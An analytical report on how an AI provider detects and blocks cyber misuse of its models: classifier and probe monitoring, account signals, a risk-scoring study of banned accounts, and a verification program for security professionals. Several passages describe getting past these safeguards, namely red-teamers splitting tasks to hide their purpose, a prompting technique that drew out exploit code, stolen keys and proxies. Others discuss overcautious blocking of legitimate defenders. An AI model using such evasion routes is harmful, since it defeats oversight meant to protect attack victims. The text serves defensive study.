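Anthropic does not block every request it flags. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief UK, it can allow, monitor or block a request to Fable 5. Monitoring can happen offline, after Claude has answered, which leaves time for slower and more powerful checks. In May 2025, Anthropic was already planning to back up its real-time classifiers with stronger offline ones that looked for jailbreak attempts. It also uses probes for monitoring. To measure false alarms on Opus 5, it had a language model grade a sample of the traffic those probes had picked out, in a way that Anthropic says preserves users' privacy.

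### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector has trouble when the thing it detects is rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious. A first check, which uses little compute, catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check, which uses more compute, examines only the flagged sessions. It catches 90% of the malicious sessions among them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

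| Invented example | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Remaining after the cheap check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Remaining after the costly check | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |

More than 99 in 100 flags from the lightweight check are wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, because there are so many harmless sessions. If the provider banned people based on those flags, it would ban about 10,000 innocent users to catch 90 attackers. After the more intensive check, investigators have about 181 sessions to read, and nearly half are malicious, but 19 malicious sessions get through.

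This arithmetic assumes that the two checks err independently, which may not be true. A professional who breaks into clients' systems with permission looks like an attacker to almost any detector, so the harmless sessions that the first check wrongly flags are likely to be hard for the second to classify too. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 7% of the final flags would be real. The second check might also catch slightly more of the malicious sessions that reach it, since those are probably the more obvious ones.

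Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence on how independent these detectors are. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so combining a probe with a classifier helps more than combining two classifiers. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about which attacks the detectors miss together than about which innocent users they flag together.

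Anthropic's real first check passes on a far larger share of traffic than the invented one. A probe that flagged 5.5% of 10 million sessions would send 550,000 to the second stage, which is manageable when a machine runs that stage. A final rate of 0.05% would leave 5,000 sessions, too many for a small team to investigate closely. These comparisons are rough because the published rates come from a weapons detector and aren't measured per session.

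Persistent attackers give a provider more chances to detect them. If each malicious session has an 81% chance of detection, an actor who runs two has about a 96% chance of being caught at least once, again assuming independent errors. The espionage and exploit groups' operations lasted weeks or months. However, an actor who finds a disguise that works will presumably use it every time, and then later sessions are no easier to catch than the first.

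### Signals that only a series of actions can give

Some misuse looks harmless in each individual exchange. The September report's chapter on scams describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to play invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary roleplay app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money, so a classifier that scored each one separately would have had very little evidence of misuse.

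Trajectory Labs, which was hired to test Fable 5.1, had a similar experience with hacking. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to get forbidden help and reported 11 possible successes. In ten of them, the testers had divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the target or the overall aim. When they did state the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Dividing tasks was not an easy way around the safeguards, since six of the ten attempts produced no working exploit and the other four needed help from a second, weaker model. But the tests confirm that a task's purpose may not appear in any of the requests a provider receives.

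Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was developing signals for misuse by agents. They name three patterns that do not fit neatly into MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack techniques:

- **Multistep autonomous execution.** The agent carries out a long chain of actions with little or no human input, for instance scanning a network, breaking into a machine and copying its files.
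- **AI-directed changes of course.** The agent decides for itself what to do next when it finds something, such as trying a newly discovered password on another server.
- **Attack tools connected to the model.** The user gives the agent direct access to hacking software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside tools to an AI model.

GTG-1002, the group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign, shows all three. It ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and connected open-source testing tools through MCP. Claude then chained the stages of the attack and made decisions along the way. Guru and colleagues note that the group's list of techniques closely resembled that of dozens of less dangerous actors, so a detector that only counted techniques could easily have underrated it.

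These signals are more useful when combined with the content of a session, because agents run by honest programmers and security testers show the same patterns. A long autonomous run on a programmer's own project is normal, but the same run on dozens of unrelated companies' servers, using passwords the agent found along the way, is hard to explain as legitimate work.

The three signals would also suit some of the September cases better than others. GTG-10007 used tool servers to connect its agents to a decompiler and a search engine for exposed systems, and left some workflows running continuously. The Russian group's malware-rebuilding agents would also have shown long autonomous runs, but a person made each targeting decision. In the group's sessions inside victims' networks, the victims' names and the commands were probably more revealing than any sign of autonomy. Guru and colleagues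 give no figures on how well the new signals work, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was using any of them when it found these operations.

Repeated text is a simpler clue. In some of the influence operations, Anthropic found nearly identical instruction files across hundreds of sessions. The hackers' skills and saved memory files would leave similar traces. Once investigators know one such file, they can search for it elsewhere. But a match with a public attack framework is weak evidence of misuse, because legitimate security testers download those frameworks too.

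### Signals from accounts

A provider can also examine metadata, information about a request other than its content, such as the account that sent it, the network address it came from and the method of payment. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, the grey-market services that resell access to Claude. It doesn't list the exact signs, but the cases of illicit distillation it describes suggest what they are.

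In the largest case, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. They relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Many honest people use one of these for privacy, but thousands of accounts that use all three and send similar requests are much more suspicious. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against the whole group at once.

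Anthropic also has classifiers for adversarial extraction, meaning attempts to harvest Claude's answers or reasoning in bulk. It counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. That volume, and the fixed prompt Alibaba's system added to each request, should have made the campaign fairly easy to detect. Either detection was slow or the operators kept finding new accounts, and the report has evidence of the latter.

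A provider can use account signals to catch people whose requests look innocent, and so can remove part of a scam without knowing that it is a scam. Most of the dating-app accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its general measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts.

The method works less well against stolen API keys, because the accounts behind them are genuine and may have years of normal use and a valid payment card. The hacktivist GTG-50029 rotated through stolen keys, which mixed the hacktivist's traffic with the owners'. The best clue in such a case would be a sudden change in the account's activity, such as the key for a shop's customer-service chatbot being used to scan websites for weaknesses.

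### What the provider cannot see

Zero data retention removes the record of a customer's prompts and answers, but some checks can still run. A probe, for example, uses activations that are available while Claude is producing an answer. Investigators who receive a flag, however, can't read the earlier sessions or search old traffic for a file that turned up in another case. The missing record most weakens signals that depend on weeks of behaviour.

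Anthropic requires data retention for some of its more powerful tools. In June 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people had to allow 30 days of retention to use Fable. Anthropic's scheme for vetted security professionals also requires retention so that the company can monitor for misuse, according to its support page, *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero retention under this scheme too. Anthropic also plans to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible customers would store the data in cloud systems they control.

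Anthropic presumably grants the exemptions to customers it has reason to trust. But if someone stole such a customer's credentials, the missing records would protect the thief too.

Cloud platforms add further gaps in detection. As of October 2026, Amazon Bedrock did not support human review of automated safety flags. A classifier there might still flag a conversation, but nobody could read it to check whether the flag was one of the many false ones. Anthropic normally requires such review for its verification scheme, so on Bedrock it admits only customers with a retention exemption. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers who want to join the scheme must set up data retention with Google and turn on sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't receive the same data from Google's other customers by default.

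Activity outside Claude is harder for Anthropic to see. Anthropic writes that it can no longer see an influence operation once it goes live, and that it relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn what happened next. It can follow a hacking operation for longer if Claude runs the commands.

Other AI companies may also hold part of the evidence. GTG-50029's agents vetted findings from several AI models. The dating-app operators used Claude for conversation, a small model from another developer for suggested replies, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic shared what it had found with the other providers, whose own logs would have contained little more than short messages and edited portraits.

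## How accounts are ranked by risk: the study of 832 banned accounts

Investigators have to decide which of the suspicious accounts found by detectors to read first. Anthropic ranks them with the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues explained the score and applied it to the 832 banned accounts, which cover the year to March 2026. Because these accounts were already banned, the study doesn't show how investigators handle a live queue.

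### How an account became data

The 832 accounts are those banned during the year that the researchers knew enough about to analyse, not all the accounts Anthropic banned. The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the methods described in the summary, and matched them to entries in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. In that catalogue, a tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

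The accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these numbers are so close, an observation is probably one technique recorded once per account, however often the person used it. If so, the data show the range of things people did with Claude but not how much they did. Someone who copied files from one computer would count the same as someone who copied them from hundreds.

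Because the analysis needed detail, the sample also probably over-represents people with long, busy histories. An account that Anthropic banned after two or three requests would rarely have left enough to analyse, and a customer with zero data retention would have left almost nothing. Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, but someone who returned under a new identity could appear twice, and a reseller's account could contain several people's work.

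### What goes into the score

ARiES has three parts, with slightly unequal weights:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | Claude's capacity to enable the harm, and the riskiness of the interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

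"Vulnerability" here refers to how much the model could contribute, although in security it usually means a weakness in the victim's system. Claude also helps assess the actors by grading their technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

Security teams have traditionally calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × impact. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve attention, and a case may score zero on a factor only because nobody has found a victim yet.

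Suppose an actor clearly intends harm and has obtained working malware from Claude, but investigators know of no victim. With invented values of 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, and equal weights, the two methods give:

- product: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0
- mean: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.57

Multiplying the three scores would give this person zero, the same as someone harmless. Adding them with the study's actual weights gives 31.5 + 28 + 0 = 59.5 out of 100, well above the study's average of 46.8. The exploit researchers of GTG-10007 are a good reason to add the scores. While they were testing exploits in their own lab, that work had no victims, so a multiplied score could have stayed near zero until they broke into something.

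Guru and colleagues also want to notice when a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no malicious intent, but the company would still want to know that its model had helped make the exploit.

Because ARiES adds its component scores, honest people can score highly too. For example, a penetration tester is paid by companies to attack their own systems. Invented values of 0.4 for threat (because of the tester's skill), 0.9 for vulnerability and 0.3 for impact give 14 + 31.5 + 9 = 54.5, which is also above the average. A high score is therefore a reason to look at an account, but a poor reason to ban it without other evidence. How often ARiES would rank an honest tester above a criminal is unknown, because the study includes only accounts that Anthropic had already judged malicious.

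Anthropic sorts the totals into low, medium, high and critical tiers. Very few accounts reached the top two. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company, used the first 11 months of the same data. Fewer than 1% of its 793 actors, or seven at most, were in the high or critical tier, so for nearly all of them the tiers only separate low risk from medium.

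### What people used Claude for

Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 actors, 574 developed capabilities for an attack, and 560 of those worked on malware.

| Use of Claude | Share of actors |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities such as malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | About 55% |
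| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate processes | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The typical actor was therefore building tools and making them harder to detect, while far fewer got real-time help inside a victim's network. Methods for manipulating cloud services were also rarer than their importance in real attacks would suggest. The September cases look very different, which fits Anthropic's warning that they are not typical. The periods covered by the study and the September report overlap from December 2025 to March 2026, so some of the September actors may be among the 832, but the study's data are anonymous.

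Verizon also checked how unusual the techniques were. MITRE lists known malicious programs and the techniques each one uses, so a technique that few programs use is probably rare or difficult. The median technique in Anthropic's data was used by 55 known programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one program or none. Defenders already know how to detect most of what these people were doing. But the method can't identify a new technique, because Anthropic had already fitted every observation into MITRE's existing catalogue.

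More misuse doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. When actors sought Claude's help with getting into a network, phishing made up 44% of the techniques. But phishing's share of break-ins in Verizon's collection of security incidents has hardly changed in several years. Verizon suggests that better-written messages may improve the work of less experienced groups without fooling more organisations. It also says that it does not measure fraud against individuals.

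### Lateral movement as a marker

The 54 actors who used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. Stealing stored passwords and installing web shells, which let an intruder control a web server remotely, were also three to five times more common among the highest-risk actors than in the whole sample. Mass-market methods such as phishing were about equally common at the top and bottom of the ranking.

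This makes sense, because a person who moves between machines is already inside a network and has to respond to what is there. The result is also partly built into the score, because anyone who moves through a compromised network has a victim, and ARiES gives up to 30 points for consequences. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score before testing whether skill predicted it, but they do not report a similar correction for lateral movement. The finding is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic considers dangerous than of which actors went on to do the most damage.

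It seems sensible to review the actors who used Claude for lateral movement first. Lateral movement would be a bad test for deciding whom to ignore, though, because 778 of the 832 actors did not use Claude for it, and the hypothetical malware writer with no known victim scores higher than the average actor who did. It is also a late warning, since by the time Claude is helping someone reach a second machine, the first has already been compromised.

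### Skill and number of techniques

Neither an attacker's skill nor the number of techniques they used predicted the risk score well, though investigators have often judged attackers by both. Guru and colleagues measured each relationship with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. They found an r of 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores that each factor accounts for, which is about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of techniques.

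Actors' skill was not closely linked to the number of techniques they used either. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study. Anthropic attributes this to AI now performing technical work that people once had to learn to do themselves.

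That is plausible, but the weak correlation could have more ordinary causes. Claude graded skill from what people typed and which tools they used, and an expert who delegates everything to an agent may type very little. Errors in the grades would weaken any correlation with risk. The sample also leaves out people who achieved too little for Anthropic to notice or document, and perhaps the most skilled people too, if they avoided detection. Leaving out the ends of a range usually makes a correlation look smaller. The result is still a good reason to stop ranking people by skill alone, but it is weaker evidence that skill no longer matters.

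Mistakes in Claude's skill grades can't have distorted the ranking much. When the researchers removed skill from the score, the top six actors stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). However, removing skill was never likely to reorder the list drastically, because it is only one of several inputs to a 35-point component.

Anthropic expects scaffolding to be a more lasting sign of danger than any particular technique, but the study has much less data on it. None of the 13,873 observations measures it directly, because ATT&CK has no entry for it. The main evidence is the 2025 espionage campaign, which scored 100 with an ordinary number of techniques. One case can't show how well scaffolding would rank the other 831 accounts.

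### Why the interface did not predict risk

In the study, 80% of actors misused Claude Code. But Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk scores among people who used only the chat assistant, only the API or only coding tools.

This is strange because the interface is one of the inputs to the score. ARiES gives more points for the API and for coding agents, since both can automate actions. If two people behaved identically, the one using Claude Code should score higher. Either the interface is worth very few points, or the chat users scored higher on other inputs. Selection could explain the second possibility. A chat conversation usually leaves less detail than a coding agent's commands and results, so perhaps only the more alarming chat users left enough to be included in the study.

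The groups may also have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. If 80% of actors misused Claude Code, only about 166 did not, and they were split among people who used chat, the API or both. Failing to find a difference between groups that small doesn't show that they are the same, so Anthropic goes a little too far when it concludes that the interface has "no bearing" on risk.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the study doesn't give the share of honest users who use Claude Code. If most people who write software with Claude use it, 80% among people who write malware is unremarkable, but if only a small minority do, attackers strongly prefer it.

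The comparison also cannot show that coding agents add no danger, because it compares different people with different aims rather than the same person with and without an agent. In addition, the label "Claude Code" covers every degree of autonomy, from a user who only asks for a script to one who leaves an agent running inside a network overnight.

To rank accounts by risk, investigators have to look at what each person asked the tool to do. They can infer little from the choice of a coding agent, since four out of five actors chose one, and using plain chat doesn't mean an account is safe.

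### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The study's most prominent result is that the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. In its summary, Anthropic more cautiously calls the rise "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

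The top two tiers were nearly empty, so the increase in "medium or above" ratings came almost entirely from actors scoring medium where earlier ones had scored low. Many actors also scored near the border between low and medium, so a small change in scores moves many of them across it. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average rise of about six points would produce the whole increase.

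Several things other than the attackers' behaviour could have added a few points. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals in Anthropic's risk ratings. If Anthropic introduced more detectors during the year, the same behaviour would have set off more of them and looked riskier. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so a better model could raise the score of someone who made the same requests. That increase in danger would be real, but it would come from the model rather than from a change in its users. Anthropic designed the score, supplied the evidence and set the tiers, and nobody outside the company has rescored the accounts.

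Better detection could also have changed which accounts entered the study, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed to the rise. In a hypothetical example, each half of the year has 1,000 malicious accounts, of which 335 are medium risk or above and 665 are low risk. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents 20% of each group, so its sample contains 67 riskier accounts and 133 low-risk ones, and the riskier accounts make up 33.5%. In the second half, it still documents 20% of the low-risk accounts but about 51% of the riskier ones. The sample now has roughly 170 riskier accounts and 133 low-risk ones, so the riskier share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

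That would require riskier accounts to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, a large change for one year, so selection is more likely to explain part of the increase than all of it. Figures for all the accounts banned in each half would help settle this, but the study doesn't include them. Martin noted that the September report also lacks broader figures on the scale of misuse. Without such totals, Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing has little support.

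The technique counts are the best evidence of a real change, because the researchers counted techniques separately from the risk scores. Account discovery, which means looking for valid user accounts inside a system, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. All four changes suggest more work inside victims' networks and less preparation. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so it is less likely that investigators were simply writing fuller summaries in the second half.

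But these shifts are small next to a 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier actors. Guru and colleagues write that the most common techniques and their frequency didn't change much over the year. If people were doing broadly similar things in both halves, much of the jump must have come from other parts of the score or from where the cutoff between low and medium risk was set. Some drift towards more dangerous use seems likely, but probably less than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by running its current detectors over the records it still holds from the first six months and rescoring those accounts.

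## Blocking requests and verifying security professionals

Some intrusions end before a human reviewer can interrupt them. A real-time safeguard can stop a request before Claude's answer goes out, but it has much less information to act on. A request to write an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a thief or from a tester hired by the target. Anthropic therefore blocks many such requests by default and lets security professionals apply to have the blocks lifted.

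### The first automatic blocks

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was the first model with these safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic wanted to try the safeguards on a less capable model before releasing anything like Mythos to the public. During training, it also experimented with weakening Opus 4.7's hacking skills specifically. This makes it harder to judge the blocks by attackers' results with Opus 4.7, because an attack could have failed due to the blocks or the weaker skills.

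Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, divides blocked requests into two categories. Prohibited use covers activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. High-risk dual use covers work that also has a legitimate defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw to prove it is real. Anthropic blocks both by default, but verified professionals can have the blocks on dual-use work lifted.

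The border between the categories is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic's prohibited list for Claude Fable 5 includes evading security software, although the company acknowledges that defenders do this regularly. It prohibits such activities because they can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks.

The blocks on prohibited uses would have affected most of the 832 accounts in the study, since 560 of them worked on malware. But Anthropic had banned all 832 by March 2026, before it introduced the blocks.

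### Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it trained the model's classifiers to distinguish four kinds of cyber request:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
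| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

As a "safety margin", Anthropic chose to block some probably harmless requests, many of them in the low-risk category. Requests the classifiers flagged went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

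Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so by Anthropic's own account, programmers are interrupted more often in order to block Fable 5 from producing something that much cheaper models would provide.

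Still, one argument for the change is that a technique that obtains harmless material today might obtain something worse with a little more work. Anthropic presumably also wanted its models back on sale. But the 99% figure for blocked attacks applies only to one known technique, not to all attacks.

### What Opus 5 allows

Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July with looser rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model may look for flaws in source code, but its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

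Fable 5's system card describes permission to search source code as the one notable exception to the model's cyber rules. If that is right, requests to check source code must have accounted for most of Fable 5's cyber interventions. Many of those requests probably came from programmers trying to make their own software safer.

Anthropic's tests help explain why it drew the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. In the OSS-Fuzz test, Anthropic turned off the models' safeguards and had them try to find and then exploit flaws at about 830 entry points into open-source programs. In another test, it gave the models known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser to try to turn into working exploits.

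| Result with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 on this test but is much worse at exploiting them. By releasing Opus 5, Anthropic therefore gave the public nearly its best flaw-finding ability, at least for source code. Its policy for Fable 5 was to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. Once Opus 5 was widely available, there would have been far fewer such flaws.

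Anthropic argues for allowing the search because defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same information. This argument depends on the finder reporting the flaw, and GTG-10007 kept its discoveries to itself. Allowing the search only in source code partly addresses this, because outsiders usually have only the compiled version of a commercial security appliance. But if the software is open source, attackers can read the same code as defenders.

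When Opus 5's classifiers flag a request in the Claude apps or Claude Code, the request goes to Opus 4.8 by default. Developers who use the API can turn on the same fallback; otherwise, the request is blocked. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the request may fail there too.

Even if Opus 4.8 answers, the Firefox results suggest that the switch hinders an attacker, since Opus 4.8's success rate was about a sixth of Opus 5's. An attacker can make up some of that difference by retrying. If attempts were independent, ten tries at 8.8% each would give about a 60% chance of at least one working exploit. Real attempts at the same flaw probably aren't independent, since a model that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason.

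Anthropic changed its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, Anthropic wrote that anyone could use its generally available models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own source code, but warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. It had listed taking malware apart as a benign use that Fable 5's classifiers weren't meant to block, so the rules seem to have become somewhat stricter for analysts who study attackers' tools.

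### The Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which started alongside Opus 4.7, gives vetted security professionals access to Claude with fewer blocks. It is free and at first had a single level. Applicants explained their work, and in July Anthropic aimed to reply within two business days. Approval removed blocks on dual-use work but not on prohibited uses. With Opus 5, approval covered bug bounty hunting and vulnerability research, but covered penetration testing only for enterprise customers.

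In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the program would cover more dual-use work and, later, Mythos. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar strength. Three tiers replaced the single level in October. By December, every tier included Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards for each tier. Fable is not included, presumably because Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

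| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

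An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of real testing work. A security firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must show at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for every tier must also meet security rules for their logins and keys.

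Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for Specialized Access. Anthropic is also cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. A genuine security team could therefore fail to qualify because of its country or its clients.

Every tier still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and anything with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic does not present this list as complete, but it is much shorter than Fable 5's prohibited list. For example, Red Team Access permits the development of offensive tools, and testers' tools often need to get past security software, so verified testers may now be able to do some work that Fable 5 refused to everyone.

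Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data. Once Anthropic has lifted the blocks, reviewing account activity is its main remaining way to catch a member who lied on the application or an intruder in a member's account. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, an online essay, compares the program to the identity checks banks must carry out. The comparison is useful because a bank also has to learn what a customer's normal activity looks like, and it needs records to do so.

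Verification is better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. If the ShinyHunters affiliate did collect bug bounties from extortion victims, as claimed, they have a genuine record as a bug bounty hunter, one of the occupations Defense Access is meant for. Anthropic can check a tester's certificates, but it mostly has to take the tester's word that the owner of each target has agreed to the test.

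It is safer to give people the model's results without letting them direct it. In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it to write an exploit. This suits companies that want to repair their software, but penetration testers have to try things and respond to what happens, so for them a fixed list of findings is a poor substitute for directing the model.

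### What the blocks cost defenders

The day after Fable 5's launch, Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that users who tried to audit smart contracts were redirected to Opus 4.8. A smart contract is a program that holds or moves cryptocurrency, and a single flaw can let a thief empty it. Auditing a contract before it goes live is ordinary defensive work. But the code of a live contract is often public, so a thief could make the same request, and the classifiers could not easily distinguish thieves from defenders.

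AppSec Santa (2026), an application security site, describes an earlier case in which a researcher doing legitimate work was blocked in the morning and approved through the CVP that afternoon. Anthropic had learned who was doing the work, which had not changed. That delay was minor, but others have waited longer, and in December high demand pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Testing firms also need separate approval for client work, which is usually their whole business.

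According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones and includes biology and chemistry, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also predates the classifier that Anthropic added for the relaunch. Still, most of the affected sessions were probably harmless. If the rate were 5% and one session in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure), at least 98% of the sessions with a fallback would have come from innocent users.

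In many cases those users still got an answer, from the model that had been Anthropic's best publicly available one until Fable 5 appeared. They may have lost little on routine questions, but they lost more on difficult security work, where the gap between models matters most.

Anthropic largely accepts the criticism. At Fable 5's launch, it described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce the false alarms. It argued that strict cyber rules were necessary to make the model's other abilities widely available. The looser rules on Opus 5 partly addressed the complaint, since programmers could now check source code with a model nearly as good at it as Fable 5. Anthropic offers the CVP to security professionals, but admits that even approved members may find permitted work blocked.

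The program also puts defenders who aren't admitted at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. OpenAI has a similar program and in late April restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa. A company that both providers turn down would have to defend itself with weaker models, or with open ones that attackers can use too.

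### Evidence that blocking works

US government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Testers at Trajectory Labs, who tested Fable 5.1, mostly got forbidden help only when they split up a task and hid its purpose. These tests show that the blocks make misuse harder for skilled people who try for days, but they don't show how real attackers respond.

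None of the disclosed cyber cases involved Fable or Mythos, but this is weak evidence, partly because the public had Fable 5 for only 65 days of the period. Some misuse from those weeks may also not have been discovered by the end of August.

A rough calculation shows that the absence of Fable from the six cases is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Suppose the cases were spread evenly over the nine months, each at a single moment, and half of the actors would have chosen Fable if it had been available. The expected number of Fable cases would be 6 × (65 / 274) × 0.5, or about 0.7, and the chance of seeing none would be about 50% even if the safeguards had no effect. Real operations last for weeks and overlap more with the period when Fable was available, which makes its absence slightly stronger evidence. But Anthropic picked the cases for their novelty, so they are not a fair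 sample of misuse.

Fallback also makes the count harder to interpret. If an attacker asked Fable 5 for an exploit and Opus 4.8 answered, the harmful work would have happened on Opus. The classifiers would have stopped Fable from answering, but the attacker might still have got something useful.

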